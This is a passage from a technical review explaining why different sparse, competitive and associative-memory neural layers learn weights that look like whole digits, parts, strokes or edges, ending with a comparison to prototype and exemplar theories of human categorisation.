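Part of this difference follows from the formula. If the largest overlap is 300, a second memory passes the 0.9 mark at $n = 2$ with an overlap of 270, but at $n = 30$ it needs almost 299. Giving the memories learned at $n = 2$ the activation function for $n = 30$ would therefore reduce the number that pass the mark, without changing their weight images. The count shows how concentrated the decisions are, but it's weak evidence about what the weights look like. The number of classes a memory votes for avoids this problem because it depends only on the learned value weights.

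Networks with recognisable weights lose little accuracy here. The best and worst of the four networks differ by 36 errors in 10,000 images, and each error rate comes from a single network, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. Krotov and Hopfield trained many networks with $n = 2$ and $n = 3$, and found that those with $n = 3$ were slightly more accurate on average. The $n = 3$ networks also learned faster, with the test error first falling below 2% after 158 to 262 epochs, compared with 179 to 312 at $n = 2$. However, as *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) points out, MNIST isn't a particularly challenging dataset. The loss of accuracy could be much larger for photographs, where whole-image templates work poorly.

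The four networks differ in more than $n$. The loss raises the error of each class score to the power $2m$, and Krotov and Hopfield used values of $m$ from 2 to 4 for small $n$ but about 30 for $n = 20$ and $n = 30$. If one score is wrong by 1.5 and another by 1.1, the first adds about 3.5 times as much to the loss when $m = 2$. When $m = 30$, it adds more than 100 million times as much, so the network learns almost entirely from its worst mistakes. Krotov and Hopfield also scaled the overlaps differently for small and large $n$. The weight images therefore don't isolate the effect of steepness, although tuning each network separately is a sensible way to compare accuracy.

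### How many images make up a memory

Boukacem and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which they trained networks with 100 memories on 200 digits and changed only the steepness and the *temperature* $T$, the number by which the network divides every overlap before applying the activation function. Their $n$ is the exponent of the activation function itself, so $n = 30$ in their experiments corresponds to $n = 31$ in Krotov and Hopfield's. They used the pseudo-inverse to estimate how much each training image contributes to a memory.

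At $n = 3$, the memories were sums and differences of many digits, each with a small coefficient. As $n$ increased, similar digits such as 4, 7 and 9 often had the largest coefficients, some positive and some negative. At high $n$ and high temperature, a few images of a single digit made up almost the entire memory. For two of the temperatures, the average number of images needed to reconstruct a memory fell roughly linearly as $n$ increased, then levelled off at a very low number.

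Temperature determines how good a match has to be before the network produces a confident output. Unlike steepness, it doesn't change the ratio between two memories' contributions, because the network divides both overlaps by the same number. The largest possible overlap is 784, and Boukacem and colleagues give the temperature as a fraction of it. At $n = 30$ and a temperature of 0.85, an overlap of 700 produces an activation of about 4.4, which is enough to bring the score close to 1, while an overlap of 600 produces only 0.04. At a temperature of 0.51, an overlap of 600 produces about 190,000, so even a rough match produces a fully confident output.

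A higher temperature tends to make memories match the training images more closely, but only up to a point. With the temperature near its maximum and an intermediate $n$, the average memory was a blend of about 50 to 100 images. In a UMAP plot, these memories lay near the centres of the digit clusters, whereas those at high $n$ spread out over the clusters. The same network can therefore learn very general or very specific pictures of a digit depending on the temperature and $n$, which are both independent of the data.

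The most specific memories in this experiment are closer to exemplars than to prototypes, but this may be because the training set is small. It has 200 images for 100 memories, or two images per memory. Krotov and Hopfield's networks had 30 images per memory, so their memories must be more general to cover the training set. A steep activation function lets one image dominate a memory, but whether this happens also depends on the number of images per memory.

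### How the memories split

In the steep networks, the memories start as random speckle and change in groups before separating into different digits. Boukacem and colleagues followed them during training at $n = 30$ and found that they first became almost identical, all resembling a 1. They then changed together into a mixture of digits, typically 1 and 9, before splitting into two groups. One group returned to looking like a 1, while the other became a mixture of 4, 7 and 9, which later split again. In one run, memories that would eventually show a 3 or a 5 were still the same at epoch 1,800.

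The order of the splits was similar from run to run, though not identical. The network usually learned 1, 4 and 9 first, followed by 7, then 5 and 6, then 3 and 8, and finally 0 and 2. Digits that look alike tended to separate late, because their memories had shared most of the path. At $n = 3$, the network instead recognised only 1s for a period, then began to recognise some examples of almost every digit at about the same time.

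The mixtures just before a split are *saddles*, points where the gradient is zero, as it is at a minimum, but the loss still falls in some directions. Training can slow down near a saddle, but a small difference between two memories is enough to move them apart.

A memory can also get stuck partway through training. At $n = 25$ and temperatures up to about 0.85, the trained networks had memories for all ten digits. As the temperature rose, 0 and 2 disappeared first, followed by 3 and 8, then 5 and 6, then 4, 7 and 9. Above a temperature of 1, only memories of the digit 1 were left. This is roughly the reverse of the order in which the digits had appeared during training. A blurred weight image that combines several digits may therefore be a memory that stopped partway, and not a feature that the network uses to recognise all of them.

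To find out how pure memories form, Boukacem and colleagues reduced the problem to two memories and two training images. When both images showed the same digit, each memory could become a copy of one of them at high $n$ and high temperature. When the digits differed, each memory kept a small contribution from the other image, so the split between classes didn't produce completely pure memories. In the full network, too, memories with the same label stayed similar until late in training, then specialised in different versions of their digit.

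The starting point also affects the result. In networks trained on 1s, 7s and 9s, memories that all started near a 1 often ended up with more 1s than memories that all started near a 7. This happened when different starting points led to different saddles, and the proportions were more balanced when they all led to the same mixed saddle. If most of a layer's weight images show the same digit, that digit isn't necessarily common or hard to classify.

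### Why identical memories separate

If two hidden neurons have the same address weights and the same votes, they receive the same gradients, so they could remain identical throughout training. Thériault and Tantari (2025) explain why they don't in *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*. If we copy one memory in a trained network whose gradient is zero, and give each copy half of the original's share in the output, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero.

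Thériault and Tantari prove that this point is a saddle if the competition between memories is strong enough. Moving the two copies apart in the right direction reduces the loss, so even a tiny difference between them grows. A solution of a small network is therefore an intermediate stage for a larger one, which fits the tree of splits that Boukacem and colleagues observed. The proof applies to Thériault and Tantari's version of the model, in which images and memories have unit length and an exponential, $e^{\beta\, w \cdot x}$, replaces the power. A larger $\beta$ makes the exponential steeper. With $\beta = 18$, a memory with a cosine similarity of 0.9 has about six times the weight of one with 0.8, while with $\beta = 6$ it has less than twice as much.

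We can also use this result to speed up training. We can train a few memories, copy them, push the copies apart and continue training, instead of training 1,000 nearly identical memories until they separate. In Thériault and Tantari's experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this gave similar accuracy in much less time. With copying, training time grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of memories, rather than in proportion to it.

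Their trained memories look like digits and also work like prototypes. With 1,000 memories, the network gave about 98% of test images the same class as the most similar memory. The two classes matched for about 99% of the images the network classified correctly, but only about 70% of those it got wrong. The most similar memory is therefore a good explanation of most decisions, but a less reliable one for mistakes, which people would most want to understand.

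### Prototypes without a steep function

*Unsupervised prototype learning in an associative-memory network* (Zhen, Wang and Zhou, 2017) found digits in the weights of a network with a much less steep activation function. The network's 500 memories were trained without labels on black-and-white versions of all 60,000 MNIST training images, using an energy function with exponent 2. The memories formed ten clear groups, and those in each group looked like different handwritten versions of one digit. Krotov and Hopfield had found only features at the same exponent.

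The two networks have different training objectives. A classifier only has to tell the digits apart, so its weights can concentrate on the pixels where they differ. Zhen and colleagues' network is trained to assign high probability to the training images. Their method, contrastive divergence, strengthens each memory's response to training images and weakens its response to images the network generates. This is meant to make the generated images resemble the real ones, which requires the network to represent whole digits. Zhen and colleagues suggest that this difference in objectives may explain why their memories are prototypes.

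At exponent 2, however, the objective can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a network has two memories, $a$, which shows a 4, and $b$, which shows a 7. We can replace them with $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, a mixture and a contrast. For every image $v$,

$$\Big(\frac{(a+b)\cdot v}{\sqrt 2}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{(a-b)\cdot v}{\sqrt 2}\Big)^2 = (a\cdot v)^2 + (b\cdot v)^2,$$

so the energy doesn't change, and neither do the probabilities. The objective is just as well satisfied by features as by digits. Something else must have favoured the digits, perhaps the starting weights, which Zhen and colleagues don't describe. Above exponent 2 this equality no longer holds, and they report that the memories were still always prototypes. Krotov and Hopfield's memories were features at $n = 3$, so these results are better evidence that the objective matters.

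In the same study, a steeper activation function still helped the network store more patterns. The researchers trained 500 memories on noisy copies of 80 random patterns. At exponent 2, the memories merged into a few large groups instead of separating the 80 patterns. Raising the exponent to 5 fixed this, as did using 2,000 memories at exponent 2. A less steep network may therefore learn separate prototypes if it has enough memories.

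Thériault and Tantari's model shows more directly how an objective can produce recognisable weights. It learns to give a high probability to each image together with its label, instead of only predicting the label from the image. Wherever the gradient is zero, each memory is exactly

$$w^\mu \propto \sum_i r_{i\mu}\, x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is a training image and $r_{i\mu}$ is the probability that memory $\mu$ accounts for it, given its label. A probability can't be negative, so a memory never contains a subtracted image. It has to be a blend of training images, whereas a classifier's weights can be a contrast between classes. Steepness then determines how many images have a noticeable share in the blend. When Thériault and Tantari lowered $\beta$, the memories became less sharp and less varied.

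The model can also learn readable weights without labels. Trained on 6-by-6-pixel patches of MNIST digits, it learned recognisable patterns and sorted them into ten groups of its own, although patches this small can show only parts of a digit.

The classical Hopfield network also forms prototypes at $n = 2$, but these are stable states of the whole network and not the address weights of any one neuron. Like Kanerva's memory with its noisy circles, it can recover a clean pattern after storing only noisy copies. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* gives the strength of this effect as proportional to

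$$m(1-2p)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of copies and $p$ is the probability that noise flips a pixel. For 100 copies, this is 36 if $p$ is 0.2 but only 4 if $p$ is 0.4. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* contrasts such prototypes with the features that Krotov and Hopfield found at the same exponent. The two findings don't conflict, because only the features are address weights.

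### Steepness and Top-K as forms of competition

A steep activation function and Top-K both prevent weak matches from influencing the output, but they treat close matches differently. The table shows the share of the total activation that each of three neurons receives in two cases. Top-K uses $k = 2$ and subtracts the third-largest activation.

| Activation function | Overlaps of 300, 290 and 200 | Overlaps of 300, 295 and 290 |
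|---|---|---|
| $n = 2$ (ReLU) | 38%, 37%, 25% | 34%, 33%, 33% |
| $n = 30$ | 73%, 27%, 0% | 50%, 31%, 19% |
| Top-K | 53%, 47%, 0% | 67%, 33%, 0% |

Both rules practically exclude the third neuron when it matches poorly. If it matches almost as well as the other two, it contributes under the steep function, but Top-K still sets it to zero. A network with a steep function can therefore use one memory for a typical 1 and several for an ambiguous digit. Top-K always keeps up to $k$ neurons, even if only one matches well, although subtraction reduces the influence of the weaker ones.

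The activation function affects what the neurons learn. In an SDMLP with $k = 10$, an image can contribute to the weights of ten neurons, even if the tenth matches it poorly. In a steep network with $n = 30$, a memory that matches an image poorly would learn very little from it. For the same data and number of neurons, we might expect a steep network to learn more specific pictures than an SDMLP with a large $k$. None of these studies trained both kinds of network on the same images, so this remains a prediction.

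Both forms of competition can leave some neurons unused. Thériault and Tantari found that with a large number of memories and a high $\beta$, many memories stayed noisy and didn't help with classification, much like dead neurons in a Top-K layer. To fix this, they let $\beta$ increase during training, similar to how the SDMLP gradually reduces $k$, and changed the loss so that $\beta$ didn't increase too quickly. With 1,000 memories, this raised accuracy on MNIST to 96%, compared with 91% for the best fixed $\beta$ they list.

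Krotov and Hopfield used a different safeguard: they rescaled each memory's update so that its largest weight change always had the same size, even if the gradient was tiny. A memory that rarely matters for the output can therefore keep moving towards the images it matches best, as long as it has a positive overlap with some of them. Almost every memory starts with a positive overlap with almost every MNIST digit, because the initial weights average −0.3 and the background pixels have the value −1.

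Large weights distort the competition even more when the activation function is steep. Making all of a memory's weights 10% larger makes its overlaps 10% larger, which multiplies its contribution by about 16 at $n = 30$. The SDMLP prevents this by keeping each memory's weight vector at unit length, but Krotov and Hopfield only limit each individual weight, so a memory with strong weights in every pixel still has an advantage over one with many weights near zero.

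## Sparse layers trained without labels: whole objects, parts or edges

In the SDMLP and the steep dense associative memory, only a few neurons influence the output for any one image, but this sparsity alone doesn't make weights look like whole animals or digits. Equally sparse layers can learn pen strokes, noses or striped patches instead, and the clearest examples come from training without labels.

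Many of these layers belong to *autoencoders*, networks that turn an image into the activity of a hidden layer and try to rebuild the image from that activity. The output has one entry per pixel, so every hidden neuron has two weight images, one of its address weights and one of its value weights. In methods that have only value weights, researchers call these weights *dictionary atoms*.

### From strokes to whole digits

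Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, built an autoencoder whose only nonlinearity is Top-K activation. For an image $x$, it computes

$$z = W^{T}x + b,$$

masks all but the $k$ largest entries of $z$, and rebuilds the image as $\hat{x} = Wz + b'$. Gradient descent then changes the weights of the $k$ active neurons to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. The network uses the same matrix $W$ in both steps, so a neuron's address weights and value weights are the same picture. As in the SDMLP, $k$ falls gradually during training so that fewer neurons die.

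On MNIST, the weight images depend strongly on $k$, the number of active neurons. With 100 active neurons they show short, local strokes, and with 40 they show longer ones. With 10 they cover so much of the digit that they no longer divide it into parts, and Makhzani and Frey call them "too global". These features were also the least useful for classification, with an error rate of 2.10%, compared with 1.35% at $k = 25$ and 1.54% at $k = 40$.

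We can explain the trend by counting how many pixels each active neuron has to reproduce. Suppose a digit has 150 pixels with ink, and the active neurons divide them up without overlapping. Each neuron then has to reproduce an average of 1.5 pixels if 100 are active, about 4 if 40 are active, 15 if 10 are active, and all 150 if only one is active. Real strokes are longer than this because they overlap and because negative weights can remove surplus ink, but each neuron still has to reproduce more of the image as $k$ falls.

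At $k = 1$, the sparsest setting of the autoencoder, one neuron has to rebuild the whole digit. If we ignore the biases, the reconstruction is $(w \cdot x)\,w$, a scaled copy of the neuron's weights. For a group of similar digits, the best $w$ is close to their average, so the network learns prototypes in nearly the same way as the spherical k-means method described earlier.

Ten active neurons in an SDMLP can all look like whole frogs because their contributions don't have to add up to a picture. Each neuron adds to the score for a class, and all ten can add to the score for "frog". In an autoencoder, ten similar frogs would reproduce the same body ten times and leave out the background.

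The difference also appears in the learning rule. Let $d = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the image that the reconstruction misses. Without biases, one step of gradient descent changes the weights of an active neuron by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,\big[(w_i \cdot x)\,d + (w_i \cdot d)\,x\big],$$

where $\eta$ absorbs a factor of 2. If the active neurons' weights have unit length and are perpendicular to each other, the second term is zero and the neuron learns only from $d$. Suppose one active neuron already reproduces the stem of a 4. The stem is then missing from $d$, so the other active neurons learn the rest of the digit. The SDMLP instead adds a multiple of the whole image to every active neuron.

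Makhzani and Frey also trained on 8-by-8-pixel patches cut from CIFAR-10 photographs. At $k = 50$, the weights became edge-detecting Gabor filters. A patch of this size rarely contains a whole object, so the network had little opportunity to learn whole objects.

### Edges from sparse coding

Edges had already appeared in a method from the 1990s. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few learned patterns. In its common form, *sparse coding* looks for atoms $w_i$ and amounts $a_i$ that minimise

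$$\Big\|x - \sum_i a_i w_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|,$$

summed over all patches. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, known as the L1 penalty, makes activity costly, and $\lambda$ sets its price. The method has no address weights. For each patch it solves for the amounts $a_i$, and then it adjusts the atoms.

Each learned atom covers a small region of the image, has an orientation, and responds to detail of a particular size. Olshausen and Field compared the atoms with the receptive fields of simple cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

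The penalty produces this structure, since good reconstruction and uncorrelated activity don't lead to edges on their own. In a second paper from the same year, Olshausen and Field (1996) calculated the principal components of 8-by-8 patches. For a given number of components, these give the smallest possible squared error and their activities are uncorrelated, but their patterns extend across the whole patch.

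Suppose two perpendicular atoms, $w_1$ and $w_2$, each show one edge, and a patch contains only the first. The amounts are 1 and 0, and the penalty is $\lambda$. We could replace the atoms with the mixture $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the contrast $(w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the same exchange that left the energy of Zhen and colleagues' memory unchanged at exponent 2. The reconstruction would be just as good, but both amounts would be 0.71, raising the penalty to $1.41\,\lambda$. For a patch that contains both edges equally, the mixture would give the lower penalty. The penalty therefore favours patterns that often occur alone, and in small patches of photographs these are edges.

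The L1 penalty works only if the atoms have a fixed length. Otherwise the network can double an atom's length and halve its amount, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the atom's penalty. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder with the L1 penalty but without fixed lengths. Its activity still became sparse, but its weights didn't form edge detectors or any other recognisable pattern.

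*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined dictionaries with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions. Such atoms can't all be perpendicular, and many combinations of them reproduce the same patch. The sparsity penalty selects a combination with little activity, but it also reduces the amount of each active atom below what the best reconstruction requires. This is one reason *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses Makhzani and Frey's Top-K rule instead.

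### The same photographs with two kinds of sparsity

Training on small patches can't be the only reason sparse layers learn edges, because Bricken and colleagues also found edges after training on whole images. They trained autoencoders with 10,000 neurons to reconstruct CIFAR-10 photographs. With the L1 penalty and unit-length weights, the address weights became Gabor filters or textures rather than pictures of whole objects.

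The Top-K version gave a very different result. In a random sample of 625 neurons, some had weights that looked like particular training images, including cars, planes, dogs and frogs. Others were completely white, with large, nearly uniform weights. Bricken and colleagues think these were greedy neurons that ranked in the top $k$ for every image.

These autoencoders have separate address and value weights, $w_i$ and $v_i$, which helps to explain the copied images. With plain gradient descent, the updates would be

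$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(v_i \cdot d)\,x, \qquad v_i \leftarrow v_i + \eta\,a_i\,d .$$

The address weights accumulate scaled copies of whole images, so a neuron active for only a few images could end up with one of them as its address. If greedy neurons permanently occupied most of the $k$ places, the other neurons would be active only rarely. The value weights accumulate what is missing from the reconstruction, which fits the paper's remark that the value weights of the Top-K network contained spots of colour.

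But the L1 network's address weights are also sums of whole images, and they became edges, presumably because images with positive and negative coefficients cancelled. So the update rule alone doesn't determine what the weights become. The rule is also only approximate here, because the networks were trained with Adam.

The L1 and Top-K networks differed in more than their sparsity rule, because only the L1 networks had unit-length weights. Most of the sparsity in the Top-K networks came from dead neurons, and the random sample may include some. The published images of L1 weights show the neurons that responded most strongly to a photograph of a red car, so none of those neurons are dead. An experiment with unit-length weights in both networks and random samples of living neurons would be much more informative.

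### Sparsity from noise

Training with noise can replace both the penalty and the Top-K rule. The denoising network from Bricken's thesis, whose Gabor filters and centre-surround patterns came up earlier, is the main subject of Bricken and colleagues. It receives an image with added noise $\varepsilon$ and has to reconstruct the clean image:

$$h = \max\big(0,\; W_e(x + \varepsilon) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,h + b_d .$$

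The loss is the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, with no sparsity term, and $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every pixel.

The noise that reaches a neuron has a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w_i\|$. Suppose this is 0.5. If the neuron's input without noise is −1.5, the noise pushes it above zero only about 0.1% of the time, so the neuron almost always outputs zero and blocks the noise. If the input is 1.5, nearly all the noise gets through to the reconstruction. A neuron therefore causes the least damage when its input is far below zero for most images and far above zero for the few where it helps. Longer weight vectors don't improve the ratio of signal to noise, because they amplify the noise as much as the image.

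Two active neurons with identical unit-length weights receive identical noise, so the sum of their activities has a noise variance of $4\sigma^2$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ if their weights are perpendicular. The network can therefore also reduce its error by giving neurons different weights, provided that they still respond to something useful in the images. Bricken and colleagues derive three corresponding terms, which favour sparse activity, a wide margin around zero and specialised weights.

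In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, the structured weights began to appear at a noise level of $\sigma = 0.1$ and were clearest between 0.3 and 1.5. More noise produced more centre-surround patterns, which never appeared with the L1 penalty alone. They suggest that these patterns are less sensitive to noise because they cover a smaller part of the image.

Sparsity again increased without structure in one of their control experiments, which replaced the ReLU with a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at both ends. On CIFAR-10 pixels, this network also became sparser with more noise, but it didn't develop edge detectors. It stayed less sparse than the ReLU network, so it may not have been sparse enough to develop them.

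Bricken and colleagues judged by eye that the weights are specialised. They also tried several numerical measures, including the cosine similarity between neurons, but none showed the edge detectors to be more specialised than random speckle. Random vectors in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so low similarity can't distinguish structure from noise.

### Parts from non-negative weights

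A striped patch needs negative weights for its dark stripes. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) forbids them. It places the images in the columns of a matrix $V$ and looks for two smaller matrices that solve

$$\min_{W,H}\; \|V - WH\|^2 \quad \text{with all entries of } W \text{ and } H \text{ non-negative.}$$

Each column of $W$ is a component with one entry per pixel, and each column of $H$ gives the amount of each component in one image. In *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, Lee and Seung (1999) applied NMF to photographs of faces and obtained components that look like parts of a face, such as noses and mouths.

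The NMF objective has no sparsity term, so the parts have to come from the non-negativity constraint. Consider images of four pixels that show a left bar $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, a right bar $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, or both bars $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. If we have two components and can subtract, the left bar and the double bar are enough, because the right bar is their difference. Without subtraction, they can't produce the right bar, because any use of the double bar also lights up the left-hand pixels. The left bar and the right bar are the only pair of non-negative components that reproduces all three images, so NMF has to divide the picture into pieces that can occur separately.

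Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, give two ways of finding the components, one for the squared error and one for a measure based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the squared error, the update of the components is

$$W_{ia} \leftarrow W_{ia}\,\frac{(VH^{T})_{ia}}{(WHH^{T})_{ia}} .$$

Every quantity in the fraction is non-negative, so a weight can shrink towards zero but never change sign.

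In the same paper, Lee and Seung contrast NMF with two older methods. Principal component analysis represents each image by combining many patterns that partly cancel each other. Vector quantisation, which includes k-means, assigns each image to a single pattern, so the patterns it learns are prototypes. NMF combines several patterns per image, like principal component analysis, but without cancellation. On the four-pixel images, vector quantisation would need a third pattern for the double bar.

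Non-negativity doesn't always lead to parts. With as many components as images, NMF could copy every image into $W$ and have no error, so learning parts also depends on having too few components to do this. The SDMLP also has non-negative weights but still learns whole animals, since its neurons contribute to class scores and don't have to add up to an image. The parts also depend on the data. The faces were frontal views, which the researchers had aligned by hand on a 19-by-19 grid, so a nose always covered roughly the same pixels. In unaligned photographs, no fixed set of pixels would correspond to a nose.

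### A winner and a runner-up

A layer can also learn without labels and without reconstructing anything. Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, looked for a rule in which each connection changes only according to the activity of the neurons it joins, as they assume happens in the brain. In the fast version of their method, the network ranks the neurons by how strongly they respond to an image $v$. The winner then moves towards the image and the runner-up moves away from it, while all other neurons stay the same. In the simplest case, the change is

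$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, g\,\big(v - (w \cdot v)\,w\big),$$

with $g = 1$ for the winner and $g = -\Delta$ for the runner-up. Krotov and Hopfield used $\Delta = 0.4$ for MNIST and 0.3 for CIFAR-10. The subtracted term $(w \cdot v)\,w$ keeps the winner's weights close to unit length.

The runner-up's update can create negative weights even though the images have no negative pixel values. Suppose the image is $(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$ and the runner-up's weights are $(0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)$. With $\Delta = 0.4$ and a large learning rate of 0.5, the new weights are about $(0.74, -0.12, 0.68, 0)$. Ink in the second pixel now lowers this neuron's match score, so the neuron is less likely to come second for the same image again. Over time, this makes two neurons with similar weights more different.

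In their experiments, Krotov and Hopfield kept the sum of the fourth powers of the weights at 1 and ranked neurons by a dot product that cubes each weight. A weight of 0.5 then influences the ranking 125 times as much as a weight of 0.1. The ranking depends mostly on the pixels with the strongest weights, so a neuron can rank first without matching the whole digit.

They trained 2,000 neurons on MNIST this way, froze the address weights and then used labels to train the votes. The test error was 1.52%, compared with about 1.5% for a network of the same size that learned all its weights from labels. So features learned without labels can be just as useful for recognising digits as features learned with them.

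Krotov and Hopfield displayed the weights of 20 random neurons. Some resemble digits from the training set, but the weights range from −0.48 to 0.585, so they also encode where ink is absent. The researchers conclude that the weights aren't copies of training images. Negative weights rule out only an unaltered copy, though, because one digit minus part of another would also have them. The neurons' responses are stronger evidence. Two of the 20 show a slanted line and a corner, one counts toward 7 and against 0, and others respond to two different digits. Each decision combines the outputs of several neurons, so the layer isn't simply comparing the image with a list of templates.

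The two networks also have different weights near the border of the image, where pixels almost never contain ink. The network trained with labels has large weights there, while the competitive rule leaves them at about zero. This is because when a pixel is empty, $v_i$ is zero, and the competitive rule changes the winner's weight for that pixel by $-\eta\,(w \cdot v)\,w_i$, so the weight shrinks with every win. Ordinary gradient descent leaves the weight for an empty pixel unchanged.

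Krotov and Hopfield also varied the exponent of the activation function after freezing the address weights, and found the lowest error at about 4.5. Because the weights were frozen, their images were the same for every exponent. The steepness described in the previous section shaped the weights only because it was applied during training.

On CIFAR-10, the test error was 49.25%, compared with 44.74% for the network trained with labels. Krotov and Hopfield describe 25 random neurons as a collection of "features and prototypes". When each neuron's weights are shown as a picture, the colours change smoothly, even though the rule has no information about which pixels are neighbours. The weights of the network trained with labels look speckled. The smoothness probably comes from the photographs, which the rule adds and subtracts whole, and from the shrinking term, which removes the initial speckle.

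This result shows that a layer can learn prototypes from photographs without labels and with large negative weights, so neither classification nor clipping is necessary for learning them. We can't tell from it which of the SDMLP's rules produced its pictures of animals.

### Sixty thousand digits in fifty neurons

The competitive rule assigns each image mainly to one neuron. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, the 2026 study of the memory with 50 hidden neurons mentioned at the start, takes the opposite approach. Each hidden neuron is either on or off, and any number of them can be on together. Fifty such neurons have $2^{50}$ possible states, or about a million billion. Training looks for weights $\xi_\mu$ and a threshold $\theta$ that minimise

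$$\sum_m \Big\| v_m - \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_h}} \sum_{\mu=1}^{N_h} \xi_\mu\, \Theta\Big(\frac{\sqrt{N_h}}{N_v}\,\xi_\mu \cdot v_m - \theta\Big) \Big\|^2 ,$$

where $v_m$ is a training image, $N_v$ is the number of pixels, $N_h$ is the number of hidden neurons, and $\Theta$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. In effect, this is an autoencoder with the same weights in both directions and a threshold instead of Top-K.

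After training on all 60,000 MNIST images, the network had 57,913 different stable states for them, so some images share a state. Storing a digit here means that the network settles into a sum of weight patterns that looks like the digit but needn't match it pixel by pixel. A classifier recognised 98% of the recalled digits correctly. Earlier winner-take-all versions of the memory can store at most 50 images with 50 hidden neurons.

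The neurons' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, which prevents the neurons from interfering. During recall, each active neuron adds its pattern to the image, and every other neuron responds in proportion to how much its own pattern overlaps with the added one. In the paper's theoretical model, a neuron that should be on receives an input of about 1, one that should be off receives about 0, and the threshold is 0.5. If 24 active neurons each had an overlap of 0.05 with a neuron that should be off, they would add 1.2 to its input and turn it on.

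This also explains why the weight patterns can't all be whole digits. Two patterns with only non-negative weights are perpendicular only if they share no pixels, and digits in the centre of an image nearly always overlap. The patterns must therefore occupy different pixels or contain positive and negative weights that cancel. The paper treats them as components that many digits share.

The proof that nearly all states are stable assumes random weights and far more pixels than hidden neurons. For 50 hidden neurons and 5,000 pixels, the paper's formula gives a lower bound above 0.999 on the probability that no neuron in a given state switches by mistake. For the 784 pixels of MNIST, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. The MNIST result therefore depends on what the network learned, including a threshold of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

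With 500 hidden neurons and 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the network had 49,982 different stable states. Although the states were distinct, the recalled photographs were imperfect. Classifiers reached 88% accuracy on the original photographs, 56% on the recalled ones and 40% on the states of the hidden neurons. The corresponding figures for MNIST were 99%, 98% and 95%. New images also settled into their own stable states, which resembled them, so the memory behaves more like a general code for images than a list of stored ones.

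### Comparison of the methods

Most of the methods differ in several ways at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of each column. The three values of $k$ on MNIST give the clearest comparison, because only the number of active neurons changes.

| Method | Active neurons per image | Signs of the weights | Input | Training objective | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse autoencoder | 100, 40 or 10 | Both | Whole digits | Reconstruction | Short strokes, longer strokes, nearly whole digits |
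| k-sparse autoencoder | 50 | Both | 8-by-8 patches of photographs | Reconstruction | Edges |
| Sparse coding | Few, depending on the penalty | Both | Patches of photographs | Reconstruction with an L1 penalty | Edges |
| L1 autoencoder | Few, depending on the penalty | Both | Whole photographs | Reconstruction with an L1 penalty | Edges and textures |
| Top-K autoencoder without unit-length weights | 3 to 3,000 | Both | Whole photographs | Reconstruction | Some exemplars, some uniform white images |
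| Denoising autoencoder | Fewer with more noise | Both | Whole photographs with noise | Reconstruction of the clean image | Edges and centre-surround patterns |
| NMF | Not fixed | Non-negative | Whole, aligned faces | Reconstruction | Parts of faces |
| Krotov-Hopfield rule | One winner and one runner-up learn | Both | Whole digits or photographs | Competition between neurons | Features and prototypes |
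| Memory with 50 neurons | Any number up to 50 | Both | Whole digits | Reconstruction from on-off neurons | Nearly perpendicular components |
| SDMLP, for comparison | Usually 10 | Non-negative | Whole photographs | Classification with labels | Some whole animals |

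## How the trained layers represent a category

A layer that recognises frogs could compare each image with one average frog, compare it with many stored frogs, or add up evidence from features that frogs share with other animals. Images of the layer's weights give a clue to which method it uses, but they don't show which inputs activate a neuron or whether the network depends on that neuron. Researchers have therefore measured which classes activate each neuron, changed images until a network misclassified them, and removed neurons from trained networks.

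### Prototype and exemplar theories

Psychologists have long debated the same possibilities for human categories. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. They rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance, and are quicker to confirm that it is a bird. Prototype theory explains this by assuming that people store a summary of each category and compare new objects with it. Rosch warned against inferring from these effects how the mind stores a category.

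Exemplar theory explains the same effects without a summary. In Robert Nosofsky's generalised context model (1986), people store every example they have seen and add up its similarity to the new object. In simplified form, the probability that they assign object $x$ to category $A$ is

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} e^{-c\,d(x,\,x_j)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-c\,d(x,\,x_j)}},$$

where the $x_j$ are the stored examples and $d$ is a distance in which the properties a person pays attention to count for more. The constant $c$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. A robin is typical because it is similar to many stored birds.

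This formula is closely related to a memory layer. Some versions of the model use the squared distance, and for vectors of unit length

$$e^{-c\,\|x - x_j\|^2} = e^{-2c}\, e^{2c\, x_j \cdot x}.$$

The factor $e^{-2c}$ cancels from the fraction, leaving the exponential activation of Thériault and Tantari's memory with $\beta = 2c$. An exemplar model is therefore a memory layer with one neuron per training image, and a prototype model is the same layer with one neuron per class.

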